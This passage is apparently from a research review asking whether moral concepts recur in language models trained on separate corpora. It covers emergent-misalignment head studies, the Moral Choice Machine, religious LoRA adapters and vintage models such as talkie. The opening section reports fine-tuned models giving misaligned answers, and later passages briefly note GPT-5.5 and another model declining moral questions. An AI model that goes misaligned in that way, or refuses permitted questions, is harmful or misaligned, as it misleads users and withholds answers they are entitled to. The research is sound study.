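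Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. In each model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved activations along the misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. If each top five had been chosen at random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be about 0.001.

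The heads also affected behaviour. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs for those heads, misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Replacing random heads from the same layers had little effect. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. When the outputs of the three common heads were swapped between the adapted models, the heads kept much of their effect on which answers the models favoured.

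This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because all three of Haseeb and Tahir's datasets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions for advice. A better test would be whether the same heads matter in a version of Qwen2.5-3B adapted to insecure code.

### Comparisons within one starting model

None of the work on emergent misalignment described here can show that separately trained models converge, because Soligo and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Haseeb and Tahir all compared adapted versions of the same starting model. Those versions had the same attention heads and coordinates, which let the researchers take cosines between their directions and match their heads by position. The versions also inherited whatever the starting model had already learned about harm from human text. Similarities between them may come from that shared learning, so they are little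 evidence of what models trained separately on different corpora would learn.

The cosine similarities among Reblitz-Richardson's six foundations, and between moral and other norms in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, have an even narrower scope because each compares directions within a single model. They can show how that model organises its concepts. Repeating the measurement in several models shows whether that organisation recurs, but not whether the models represent the same acts in the same positions.

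Comparisons within one starting model are still useful for planning experiments with divergent corpora. Li and colleagues found that even when two models start from identical weights and learn the same content, a change of format can nearly halve the similarity of their directions. If one model is trained on sermons and another on court records, a difference that comes mainly from the kind of writing may look like a difference in their moral concepts. A control concept extracted from the same corpora would help reveal this.

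### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar corpora

Asking a model about something that appears in no corpus might seem an easier way to escape the influence of human text than training it on a different corpus. *Preliminary evidence for value convergence in AI models* describes a test of this kind. In the prompt, the model is in charge of a mining company on a distant planet and must say whether the company should use an invented native species, the Veth, as unpaid labour. There would be no legal consequences, and the model must reason from first principles without appealing to any established consensus. Four assistant models opposed the plan out of concern for the Veth in 50 to 80% of trials, and a fifth model refused to answer.

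Assistant training could easily explain these answers, so a follow-up tested a simplified prompt on the base version of Qwen 3 8B. Of 49 coherent answers, 82% opposed the plan. Another version of the prompt threatened the model with shutdown unless it chose the most profitable policy, and 65% of 26 coherent answers still opposed the plan. With so few answers, the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. A single rater classified all the answers.

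The follow-up removed the influence of assistant training but not that of the corpus. The Veth are new to the model, but its training data almost certainly included histories of slavery, arguments about the treatment of animals and science fiction about exploited aliens. The prompt also contains many of the details that such writing presents as morally important. The Veth form lasting bonds, avoid physical harm and show distress when separated, and the plan is to capture them. The model is even asked how the plan would affect their interests before it is asked for a decision.

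Most people would also object to enslaving the Veth the first time they heard of them, and nobody would conclude that they had reached that objection without any moral upbringing. An unfamiliar prompt can test whether a model extends what it has learned to a new case. To test whether the objection depends on the training corpus, researchers would have to change the corpus, perhaps by training one model only on authors who defended forced labour, and then ask that model about the Veth.

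## Retraining an existing model on one tradition

Two studies have retrained an existing model on texts from particular periods or traditions. The Moral Choice Machine (2020) used news, old books and scripture, and *Six Llamas* (2026) used the texts of five religions. In both, any agreement among the retrained models may come from the original model's training.

### How the Moral Choice Machine scores an act

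Before their work on BERT, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, scored acts with a sentence encoder, a network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with related meanings get similar lists. Theirs was the Universal Sentence Encoder, which produces 512 numbers per sentence. To score "kill people", the system encodes the question "Should I kill people?" and two answers, "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not", and compares them:

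*bias = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)*

A positive bias means the question lies closer to "yes". The system averages the bias over ten kinds of question, including "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?", so no single phrasing determines the score.

The scores are small. Before retraining, "greet my friend" scored 0.036 and "kill people" scored −0.047. Some scores were also hard to defend as moral judgments. "Eat animal products" scored −0.061, lower than "kill people", and "torture prisoners" scored slightly above zero.

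Valence probably explains part of this. "Harm people" scored −0.058, but Schramowski and colleagues raised the score to 0.019 by changing the phrase to "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people". Harming good people is no better than harming people in general, so the adjectives must have raised the score because they are pleasant.

The researchers also tested 100 verbs, half strongly associated with pleasant words such as "rainbow" and "vacation", and half with unpleasant ones such as "cancer" and "poverty". The verbs' bias scores correlated with these associations at 0.73. Because the associations came from a separate model trained on different text, the researchers took the match as support for a "generally valid valuation in human text". But both models had learned modern English, and choosing verbs only from the two extremes inflates a correlation. The match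 may also reflect only how pleasant or unpleasant the verbs' associations are.

### Seven corpora, one encoder

To compare moral attitudes across texts, Schramowski and colleagues retrained the encoder separately on seven corpora. Three were Reuters news from 1987, 1996–97 and 2008–09, and three were books from 1510–1699, the eighteenth century and the nineteenth century. The last combined the Bible, the Quran, the Book of Mormon and Buddhist scripture with the constitutions of 193 countries, for a total of 167,737 sentences. Because these texts were pooled, the study can't compare one religion with another, or religion with law.

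During retraining, the encoder learned to predict the sentences before and after a given one, and also trained on a classification task with labelled data. The researchers then ranked about 125 acts by their bias in each version. In the table, 1 is the most approved act, and an asterisk marks a phrase that the retraining text doesn't contain.

| Act | News 1987 | News 1996–97 | News 2008–09 | Scripture and constitutions | Books 1510–1699 | Books 1700–99 | Books 1800–99 |
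|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal money | 102 | 122 | 101 | 110 | 103 | 104 | 112 |
| Kill people | 107 | 123 | 84 | 67 | 75 | 98 | 122 |
| Go to church | 94* | 19 | 27 | 11 | 110 | 73 | 57 |
| Be moral | 27 | 68 | 53 | 121 | 19 | 32 | 113 |
| Divorce my wife | 123* | 115 | 125 | 96 | 47 | 28 | 123 |

The researchers report that killing people and stealing money were extremely negative in every corpus. The ranks support this for stealing money, which never rose above 101st, but not for killing people, which was near the bottom in the nineteenth-century books and the 1996–97 news but close to the middle in scripture and constitutions. The version trained on scripture and constitutions gave every act a positive bias, including "be an evil person" at 0.029, so only the ranks are comparable between versions.

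The ratings of other acts changed much more. Going to church ranked 11th in scripture and constitutions but 57th in the nineteenth-century books. The versions retrained on books and news favoured trusting friends but not strangers, while the one retrained on scripture and constitutions favoured trusting both. Across the three news corpora, approval of eating meat fell between 1987 and 2008–09, while approval of going to work and to school rose.

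Some of these shifts, such as the decline of meat, may reflect changes in moral views, but the measure picks up a good deal besides what the writers approved of. Going to church ranked 110th in the books of 1510–1699, although for much of that time English law fined people who stayed away. "Torture my friend" was among the five most approved acts in the same books, and "divorce a rich wife" ranked first in those of the eighteenth century. "Be moral" ranked 121st in scripture and constitutions.

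### Why the constancy is weak evidence

All seven versions started from the same encoder, which its developers had pretrained on forums, question-and-answer sites, news pages and Wikipedia, where people often condemn theft. All seven may therefore rank stealing low because of a modern judgment the encoder learned before retraining.

The acts marked with an asterisk show this problem in practice. The verb "divorce" doesn't occur in the 1987 news, yet "divorce my wife" ranked 123rd in the version retrained on that news. Four of that version's five most approved acts, such as "compliment to a friend", were also phrases absent from the news. In the version retrained on scripture and constitutions, the second most approved act was travelling to Germany, which the texts never mention. The encoder could score these phrases only because it had already learned their words, or similar ones, from modern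 text.

Retraining can still change the score of a phrase that is absent from the new corpus, because adjusting the weights for one word also changes how the model encodes others. Schramowski and colleagues note that scores changed whether or not an act occurred in the text. This also weakens the evidence from the shifts, since an act can move in the ranking even if the new corpus contains no opinion about it.

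Weaker retraining makes the results look more constant. If it had changed no weights, the seven versions would have given identical results. Researchers who want to treat constancy as a finding therefore have to show that retraining was strong enough to overturn a judgment when the new text contradicted it. For example, they could retrain the encoder on text edited to praise theft and check whether stealing rises in the ranking. If it does, its low rank after retraining on unedited text would at least show that the unedited text hadn't contradicted the encoder's original judgment.

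### Low-rank adaptation

The Moral Choice Machine's retraining could adjust the encoder's own weights. Researchers who adapt today's much larger models often leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them, a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's weights are in large tables, or matrices, that multiply the activations at each layer. LoRA freezes such a matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin ones:

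*W′ = W + (α / r) · BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, as some matrices in Llama-3.1-8B do, then *B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns. *r* is the rank, and *α* sets the strength of the addition. With *r* = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. *B* normally starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the original. Researchers call the trained pair of matrices an adapter, and they can remove it or swap it for another.

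*CounterMoral* (2026), a study of techniques for changing models' moral judgments, describes LoRA as appealing for fitting models to different ethical frameworks because it doesn't alter the base model. Leaving the base model unaltered is a problem for a test of re-emergence, because each adapted model still uses the original weights, *W*, for every answer, and those weights contain everything the base model learned from human text.

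The formula also shows why differences between adapted models are more informative than similarities. Write *Δ₁* and *Δ₂* for the additions made by two adapters. Given the same incoming activations *h*, the outputs of the two adapted matrices differ by:

*(W + Δ₁)h − (W + Δ₂)h = (Δ₁ − Δ₂)h*

When two models adapted from the same weights pass the same input through a layer, the inherited term *Wh* cancels in the difference between their outputs. It remains in what the outputs have in common, and may account for most of it. The cancellation is less clean over a whole network, because each layer changes what the next one receives. Still, identical starting weights can't by themselves make two models disagree, so if the models reliably disagree, something in the adaptation caused it.

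### Six Llamas

*Six Llamas* (Neuman and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to adapt five copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each to the texts of a different religion. A sixth copy was left unmodified as a control, and all six answered the same 17 ethical prompts. Unlike the Moral Choice Machine, this design keeps the religions separate and uses a model that can explain its answers.

The religious texts came to 100 million tokens (words or word fragments), according to *Recent Work*, the research team's page. Meta trained the original model on about 15 trillion tokens, 150,000 times as many. Web text on that scale includes a great deal of scripture, commentary and argument about religion, so each adapter added emphasis to a tradition already present in the model's training data.

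Agreement among the five adapted models would be unsurprising for the same reason. The same page summarises the team's earlier comparison of six leading models, none adapted to a religion. All six put care and fairness ahead of authority, loyalty and sanctity. If the Llamas adapted to different religions all put care first, they might have kept that ordering, so a model that put sanctity first would be more informative.

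Seventeen prompts can reveal large differences between two models but can't establish that they agree. Even if the prompts were a random sample of moral questions and an adapted model gave the same verdict as the control on all 17, the two could still disagree on up to about 16% of such questions, at 95% confidence. Hand-written prompts aren't a random sample, as Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out about their own 17 in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*.

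A single model's verdicts can also vary widely across versions of the same dilemma. Dasdan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Six Llamas*, tested the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B on 31 variants of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. The model recommended intervening in 19, recommended against it in one and gave no definite recommendation in 11. The researchers kept only one answer per prompt, so they couldn't separate the effect of the wording from chance variation. With so much variation in one model, a difference between, say, a Buddhist and a Christian adapter on one trolley prompt would mean little unless it persisted across several rewordings and repeated answers.

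### Why an unmodified control is not enough

Comparing an adapted model with the original shows the combined effect of the new text's content and of adaptation itself. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, found that the effect of adaptation itself can be large. They trained adapters on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone with one of six beliefs about themselves, such as that they are worthless or that they are worthy. The models then completed a questionnaire, choosing among six replies to each situation, one for each belief.

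In three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, adapters trained on emotionally neutral replies raised the share of "worthy" choices by 13.9 to 24.4 percentage points. Adapters trained on "worthy" replies raised it by only 5.0 to 16.7 points more than the neutral adapters did. If researchers had compared the "worthy" adapters only with an unmodified model, they would have attributed the whole rise to the belief. A study of religions therefore needs at least one more adapter, trained on a similar amount of text without religious or moral content, perhaps farming and navigation manuals.

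The form of the text matters too. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on sentences presented as its own replies, its choices on parts of the questionnaire that the training hadn't covered moved 22.0 points towards the trained belief. When they presented the same sentences as examples on a therapy worksheet, the shift was 11.2 points. As with the datasets that Li and colleagues rewrote as code, a difference in form between two religious corpora could therefore be mistaken for a difference in doctrine.

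Researchers could use a neutral adapter as the control and check whether all five religious adapters move the model's verdicts in the same direction. If they did, and the neutral adapter didn't, the base model's existing judgments could not explain the shift on their own. This is the closest adaptation comes to evidence of convergence, but the shift could still be inherited from the base model. Llama-3.1-8B has learned from modern text what religious people tend to think, and each adapter might strengthen that one general idea of piety.

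Wu and colleagues found signs that adapters can work this way. They reproduced part of the effect of training by adding a single direction to the activations of a model with no adapter, so the model already had some of the structure that the adapters used.

*Weird-SFT Religious Behavioral-Attribute LoRA Adapters*, by AtakanTekparmak, a developer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes 27 adapters for Qwen3.5-4B that could test this for religion. Each was trained on about 90 first-person statements about devout habits such as diet, dress and times of prayer. The statements express no values and never name the religion. If an adapter trained only on statements about diet changed the model's answers about, say, forgiveness, the link between the two would have to come from the base model. A model trained from scratch on the same statements would not have that link.

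### What from-scratch versions would need

To retrain the Moral Choice Machine from random weights, researchers would train a separate encoder on each corpus. The corpus of scripture and constitutions is currently too small for this. If its sentences average 25 words, it has about 4 million words, less than half the smaller amount of text that Vaira and colleagues used for their *Britannica* models. The researchers would also have to cut the larger corpora to a common size, because the nineteenth-century books have over 2,000 times as many sentences as the 1987 news. They would have to drop the classification task or take its labels from each corpus, because modern human labels would again give all the encoders a common source.

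The questions would also need rewriting. The word "okay" did not exist in 1699, so an encoder trained only on earlier books couldn't interpret "Is it okay to …?" They would have to ask only about acts that every corpus describes. An encoder trained on a corpus without the word "divorce", such as the 1987 news, should give it no stable score. If several such encoders trained from different random starts all placed it near the bottom, the researchers would have reason to suspect leakage or a fault in the scoring.

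The *Six Llamas* corpus is too small to train comparable models from scratch. Divided equally, its 100 million tokens would give each religion 20 million, far too few to train a network of 8 billion weights to discuss ethics. The models would have to be much smaller, and researchers would have to compare their activations, or the probabilities they assign to what happens next in a story, instead of asking for reasoned answers. Scripture doesn't mention trolleys, so researchers might replace the trolley problem with a dilemma about a boatman who can reach either one drowning man or five.

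Training the models separately would not make the religions independent. The Hebrew Bible and the Quran both tell of Joseph, whose brothers betray him, so two models that condemned the brothers might be repeating one story. Translation can create further agreement. A translator who uses "sin" for both an Arabic term and a Pali one gives the Islamic and Buddhist corpora a moral word that the original texts did not share. Training on the original languages would avoid this, but it would leave the models without a common language for the test.

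## Training from scratch on separate human corpora

If a model trained from scratch separates right from wrong, it must have learned to do so from its own corpus. Only a few researchers have trained language models from scratch on separate human corpora, and fewer have looked for moral concepts in the resulting models.

### Three small models and 80 sentences

The closest existing pilot is "Choice Against Cost", a 2026 essay. It trained three models from scratch, each with 9.5 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on 70 megabytes of text per model. One model learned from moral philosophy and scripture, another from narrative classics and the third from adventure fiction. The essay examined each model with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into simpler parts, and tested the results on 80 sentences.

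A sparse autoencoder receives unlabelled activations and learns a large set of directions, called features, from which it can rebuild them. In a common version, the strength of feature *i* for an activation *h* is:

*fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + bᵢ)*

The network then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions *dᵢ*, each multiplied by its strength:

*ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …*

Training makes the following total as small as possible, with every *dᵢ* held at length 1:

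*‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)*

The constant *λ* sets the balance between the squared distance, which is small when the rebuilt activation is accurate, and the sum of strengths, which is small when few features are active. After training, the autoencoder represents each passage with a few active features. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, which might all be about ships, or all about apologies.

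This method suits a test of re-emergence because the autoencoder learns features without being given a definition of morality. Someone must then decide which features look moral, so the results still depend on human judgment.

In the pilot, the candidate features differed among the three models. The narrative model's candidate detected only how abstract the wording was. The author admits that no feature passed the strictest test.

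The pilot found no common moral axis, but models this small might have missed one that larger models would learn. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026), a study of models trained on old Polish text, uses a common guideline of about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. By that guideline, a model with 9.5 million parameters needs about 190 million tokens, while 70 megabytes of English contains only about 18 million.

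The 80 sentences are also too few to choose among many features. Suppose an autoencoder has 1,000 features, none related to morality. If the researcher divides 80 sentences into two equal groups, the best feature will typically correlate with the division at about 0.35 by chance.

The differences between the models might also have come from something other than the corpora, because two autoencoders can learn different features even from the same model if they start from different random numbers. The corpora were not fully separate, since many novelists and writers of adventure stories grew up with scripture.

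A larger version could use stricter sentences, such as the seatbelt pairs in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, to separate wrongdoing from mere danger. Modern models' verdicts are sensitive to this difference. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, verdicts on the better and worse versions differed more when someone else bore the risk, and in none did they differ less.

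### Five languages, five models

An older study compared models trained on far more text. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2023) examined existing models for Arabic, Czech, German, English and Chinese, each trained mainly on one language, and XLM-R, a single model trained on many languages. They translated the questions that Schramowski and colleagues had used to find a moral direction in BERT, found the corresponding direction in each model and scored the same set of acts.

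The scores from the five separate models correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.92, at least as closely as any of them correlated with people's ratings (0.76 to 0.86). This appears to be strong evidence that models trained on different languages learn a common moral scale.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because the models had all learned from one English dataset before the comparison. At first, Hämmerl and colleagues averaged each model's activations over the words of a question. The resulting scores barely correlated with people's ratings in English (−0.13), Czech (0.07) or German (0.10), though they did better in Arabic (0.46) and Chinese (0.70). The high correlations came only after the researchers trained each model further, on its own language's version of the same sentence pairs, to recognise whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it.

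The sentence pairs don't teach morality directly, so the extra training may only have exposed a distinction the models already had. But the pairs contain the judgments of the people who wrote and labelled them. Training a network with random initial weights on the same pairs would show how much of the agreement the shared dataset can produce on its own.

Comparisons with the multilingual models give some support to the shared-text explanation. German and English scores correlated at 0.89 between the separate models and 0.95 within XLM-R, and Chinese and English scores at 0.91 and 0.94. But Arabic and English showed no such difference, and Czech and English scores were slightly closer in the separate models. The evidence was clearer for a version of XLM-R that other researchers had trained to produce matching activations for a sentence and its translation. Its scores agreed across languages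 more closely than any model's scores agreed with people, and Hämmerl and colleagues concluded that this training had more or less removed cultural differences.

The scores also depended heavily on single words. The English model gave "Traitors ... like you!" a positive score, apparently because of "like you". XLM-R gave a positive score to the German for "pure poison", perhaps because the German word for poison is "Gift". Words such as "kill" and "thank" have similar associations in all five languages, so models that recognised little more than pleasant and unpleasant words could still produce high correlations.

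Hämmerl and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire about moral foundations, after rewording many items that the models had misread. The models' priorities differed, but not in the ways that people's answers differ between countries. The study therefore doesn't show that the models share a moral concept or that they faithfully record separate cultures. Even without the extra training, the models would have learned from modern writers who have read many of the same translated books and followed the same world news.

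### Models trained on the past

Corpora can be separated more cleanly by date, because text from 1830 can't have been influenced by the modern web. A vintage model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. The best-known is talkie, which Levine and colleagues trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

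*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose English corpus runs from 1700 to just before the First World War. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) presents a model of Chinese from before the First Opium War. Kocur's Polish models cover 1800 to 1918.

| Model | Training text | Parameters | Published moral evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | English before 1931, 260 billion tokens | 13 billion | Verdicts on 12 contested topics |
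| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913, 54 billion tokens | 7.24 billion | None |
| Lüshi-1840 | Chinese before 1840, 1.28 billion characters | 983 million | None |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, 1800–1918, 6.7 billion tokens | 47, 107 and 349 million | A screen for prejudice |

None of the four teams looked for a moral axis. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the values of its texts and may offend, and Liu gives a similar warning about gender, ethnicity and social rank, but neither tested which values the models had learned. Luo and colleagues studied vocabulary, exploring how their model understood words whose meanings changed during industrialisation.

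Kocur came closer by checking how often the largest Polish model expressed prejudice when the prompt named no group. Of 2,577 continuations, 12.4% mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these, too few to estimate the rate well, and judged three to be prejudiced. Even a precise rate would show only that the model reproduces some of the period's hostility, not whether it also has a general distinction between right and wrong.

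### Where talkie and a modern model disagree

The closest thing to a moral comparison is an experiment on people. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to talkie, a model from 1930, would change how people saw the past. Beforehand, participants tended to think people a century ago valued kindness and honesty more than people do now. Among the 121 who talked with talkie, the average rating of people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Among the 119 who talked with GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

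To prepare the experiment, the researchers had both models complete sentences about 12 contested topics, including contraception, interracial marriage, spanking and married women's paid work. They sampled each model 25 times per topic. The models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12.

This doesn't mean that the models would disagree on five-sixths of moral questions. The researchers wanted contested topics and drew some from the survey questions on which American opinion had changed most. They also had to force GPT-5.5 to choose a side, because it had declined in 94 of 300 earlier attempts.

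Models can give opposite verdicts while sharing a moral judgment. Talkie called the death penalty for murderers justifiable because murder is such a dreadful crime. A modern model that opposes the death penalty would presumably also call murder dreadful, but give a different answer about what the state may do in response. Comparing the models' moral axes would require testing them on many ordinary acts, such as lying to a friend or rescuing a child, as well as on the topics where opinion has changed.

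The verdicts also don't clearly show that talkie reflects the views of its time. Eight of the topics came from Gallup polls, and talkie's verdict matched the majority in the oldest available poll on five of them. Coin tosses would match at least five of eight about 36% of the time. The polls began in 1935 and some date from the 1960s, so they are also a poor guide to what people thought before 1931.

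### Conditions for a valid comparison

Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for experiments with historical models. They had studies of how people respond in mind, but a test of moral concepts needs to meet the same requirements.

- *Historical grounding*: What material does the model's picture of the period rest on, and where did it come from?
- *Temporal integrity*: Does the date boundary hold in the finished system, including any later training, filters and prompts?
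- *Interaction specification*: What exactly did the model and the participants receive, and how much of it did the researchers fix in advance?
- *Comparative attribution*: What does the comparison hold constant, and what else differs?

Grounding a model in a historical period is difficult because the surviving text is only what some people wrote and later institutions kept. Books from Harvard's library make up almost 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus, and one library in Kraków digitised nearly four-fifths of the Polish text. *Chronologic (2026)*, a benchmark of how well models represent the past, warns that a model trained on old text may still struggle to write from any specific vantage point. Talkie, for example, was trained on writing by both slaveholders and abolitionists, so a moral axis extracted from it may not match the morality of any actual group.

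The wording of the test can also create a moral difference or hide one, because a vintage model can answer fluently about a situation it has misinterpreted. When Yakura and colleagues began a sentence with "For a woman to end a pregnancy is", talkie treated it as a reference to childbirth, so they had to add "deliberately". When asked when the Berlin Wall fell, Kocur's largest model gave the date as 1896 and described the collapse of a building.

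Vintage models can find even familiar situations harder in modern prose. Luo and colleagues adapted a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They removed scenes that required modern knowledge and rewrote some of the rest in an older style. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while accuracy for Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A moral test in modern English could therefore make a vintage model's concepts seem weaker than they are, so researchers should test each model on the matched situations in both styles.

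Talkie's modern twin is a much better comparison than GPT-5.5 for attributing differences between models to their training data. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge this but did not use the twin. Talkie and its twin perform similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy, but one remaining difference is the quality of their training text. In controlled trials, Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from old books transcribed by conventional scanning software as from human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Adding similar transcription errors to the twin's corpus would show whether such errors blur moral concepts.

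The twin's corpus also overlaps with talkie's, because the modern web contains the Bible, Shakespeare and many quotations from Victorian authors. Agreement between the two models would therefore be weak evidence against the shared-text explanation. Disagreement about an ordinary act, such as breaking a promise, would be more interesting, as long as both models understood the situation.

### Leakage across the cutoff

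Leakage makes two models look more alike than their intended corpora would. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's corpus for anachronisms, but imperfectly. An earlier, smaller version of the model could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of the New Deal's laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

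Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking models about historical events before and after their cutoffs. The conversational version of talkie gave informed answers about 0.9% of 1,025 later events, and the TypewriterLM version with the most leakage did so for 0.6% of 1,168. These low rates are weak evidence against leakage because the models also have limited knowledge of their own periods. The same version of TypewriterLM gave informed answers about only 20.3% of the events before its cutoff, so its training data could easily have covered many later events that it couldn't recall.

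One of the leaks that Luo and colleagues traced concerned the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Some periodicals in the corpus were dated by the year the series began, so the corpus included volumes printed decades later. A model trained on text about this law may also have been trained on arguments for racial equality from the 1960s. Luo and colleagues warn that modern social values may also have leaked in, and that questions about events wouldn't reveal them.

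Values are harder to date than facts. If TypewriterLM can describe the outcome of the Second World War, later text has leaked into its training corpus. Output that condemns slavery doesn't show a leak, because the model could have learned that view from any of thousands of nineteenth-century abolitionists.

Dating failed badly in Liu's first Chinese corpus because the method assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. It mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a reformer who died in 1929, for the name of the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. The corpus was supposed to end at 1840, but most of its text dated from 1644 or earlier, and some twentieth-century writing was scattered through it.

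For the second attempt, Liu used an AI model to classify 9,643 books by date and deleted paragraphs that mentioned later reigns or scholars. Liu added another 5,291 texts from Buddhist and Daoist collections without dating them individually. The corpus still contained late material, including 2,741 notes in a medical classic by its 1924 editor and at least four whole books that were probably written after 1840.

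Kocur estimates that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the Polish corpus is later material, much of it in modern translations of older works. These proportions are small, but the higher one comes to about 87 megabytes, more than the entire corpus of each model in "Choice Against Cost".

A small addition can also have a measurable effect. Liu trained two models with 294 million parameters on nearly the same text, but gave one extra court records and other books from after the cutoff, equal to 2.7% of the original corpus. Liu compared how well each predicted a history of the period, relative to a modern model. Prediction was 33% worse for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820 in the model without the extra text, and 16% worse in the model with it. The two models' predictions began to diverge in the 1820s, when the extra court records began.

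Researchers could use the same method to measure moral leakage. They could add known amounts of modern moral writing to a vintage corpus, perhaps 0.1% and then 1%, retrain the model and see how far its moral axis moved. If 0.1% made no difference, a similar amount of accidental leakage would be less worrying. This would be a better safeguard than asking the model about later events, since Liu concludes that none of the study's tests would have detected the late material still in the Chinese corpus.

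### Modern judges in the conversational versions

A model trained on a clean corpus can still acquire modern values when its developers teach it to converse. Levine and colleagues began talkie's conversational training with etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and other old books. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern Anthropic model, then judged talkie's answers, and training favoured those it preferred. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

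Levine and colleagues say that this process inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. The smaller version wrote in the style of internet lists afterwards, but they don't report whether its moral views also changed. The judge rated how well talkie followed instructions, but it may also have given higher ratings to answers that seemed considerate by modern standards. If conversational talkie gives similar answers about cruelty to a modern assistant's, Claude could be the common source.

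This complicates the results on the 12 contested topics. Yakura and colleagues describe the historical model as having no instruction training when they explain how they collected its verdicts, but elsewhere call the deployed system instruction-tuned. In conversation, participants often pointed out that talkie endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups unequally. Many people in 1930 did the same, but a modern judge's influence on a model trained on an old corpus could produce a similar mixture.

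Modern models don't even judge old text the same way. Kocur had five of them apply the same written definition of prejudice to 301 passages from the Polish models. The highest resulting rate of prejudice was 6.3 times the lowest. A different judge might therefore have given talkie a noticeably different character.

Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of TypewriterLM's conversational training. Each answer could use only words from an old source passage, plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". But Claude Opus wrote the initial questions, and a modern model selected which answers to keep. The vocabulary restriction can't prevent that model from favoring, say, kindly passages over cruel ones.

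The safest way to avoid this influence is to test base models, which have not been trained to be helpful. Liu and Kocur released no conversational versions, and Levine et al. and Luo et al. also released base models. A researcher can describe an act in the style of the period and compare the probabilities of continuations such as thanks and punishment.

### Comparing historical English with classical Chinese

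English and Chinese writing from before 1840 are probably the most separate large corpora for which vintage models already exist. The two literatures developed in unrelated languages, under different religions and institutions, and with limited contact. Polish writing would be a worse comparison for English because Poland and England shared Christianity, Latin learning and many translated books. Liu also mentions two Japanese vintage models, but Japanese writers had studied the Chinese classics for more than a thousand years.

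The existing models are too unequal for a fair test, because Talkie has about 13 times as many parameters as Lüshi-1840 and far more training text. A better plan is to train a new English model with Liu's architecture on a corpus of about the same size as Liu's. A few percent of TypewriterLM's corpus would be enough, if all the selected text dated from before 1840. The English texts should also resemble the Chinese ones in genre. Official histories, commentaries on the classics and religious texts dominate Liu's corpus, so chronicles, biblical commentary and sermons would be better matches than novels and newspapers.

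This experiment would need little computing time. Liu trained Lüshi-1840 in 21 hours on a single high-end processor. At that rate, training ten models in each of two languages, enough to measure the variation between repeated runs, would take about 420 hours, or under three weeks.

The researchers would then have to remove as much contact between the corpora as they could. Ending the English corpus in 1840 would exclude James Legge's influential translations of the Confucian classics, published from 1861, but some earlier translations would remain. The Chinese corpus might contain works by Jesuit missionaries, who had been writing about Christianity in Chinese since the sixteenth century. Older borrowings are harder to find. The medieval Christian legend of Barlaam and Josaphat, which circulated widely in English, retells the life of the Buddha, so each corpus may contain a version of the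 same story about giving up wealth and power.

People who know both literatures could write test situations in each language with matching structures. The researchers would take the labels from each corpus, compare the two axes on acts that neither set of labels covers, and use the distinction between deliberate and accidental action as the non-moral control.

If the shared-text explanation is right, the two models should mostly disagree. If the explanation is instead shared human circumstances or natural abstraction, both should still rank helping a stranger well above betraying a friend, but they might disagree about cases in which duties conflict. In the *Analects*, a collection of Confucius's sayings, a nobleman praises a man who testified that his own father had stolen a sheep. Confucius replies that among his people, fathers and sons cover for each other, and that uprightness lies in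 doing so. A model trained on centuries of commentary on that passage might rank the son's testimony lower than an English model would.

Strong agreement on acts that the labels didn't cover would be the best evidence so far against the shared-text explanation, although it would come from only one comparison between traditions.

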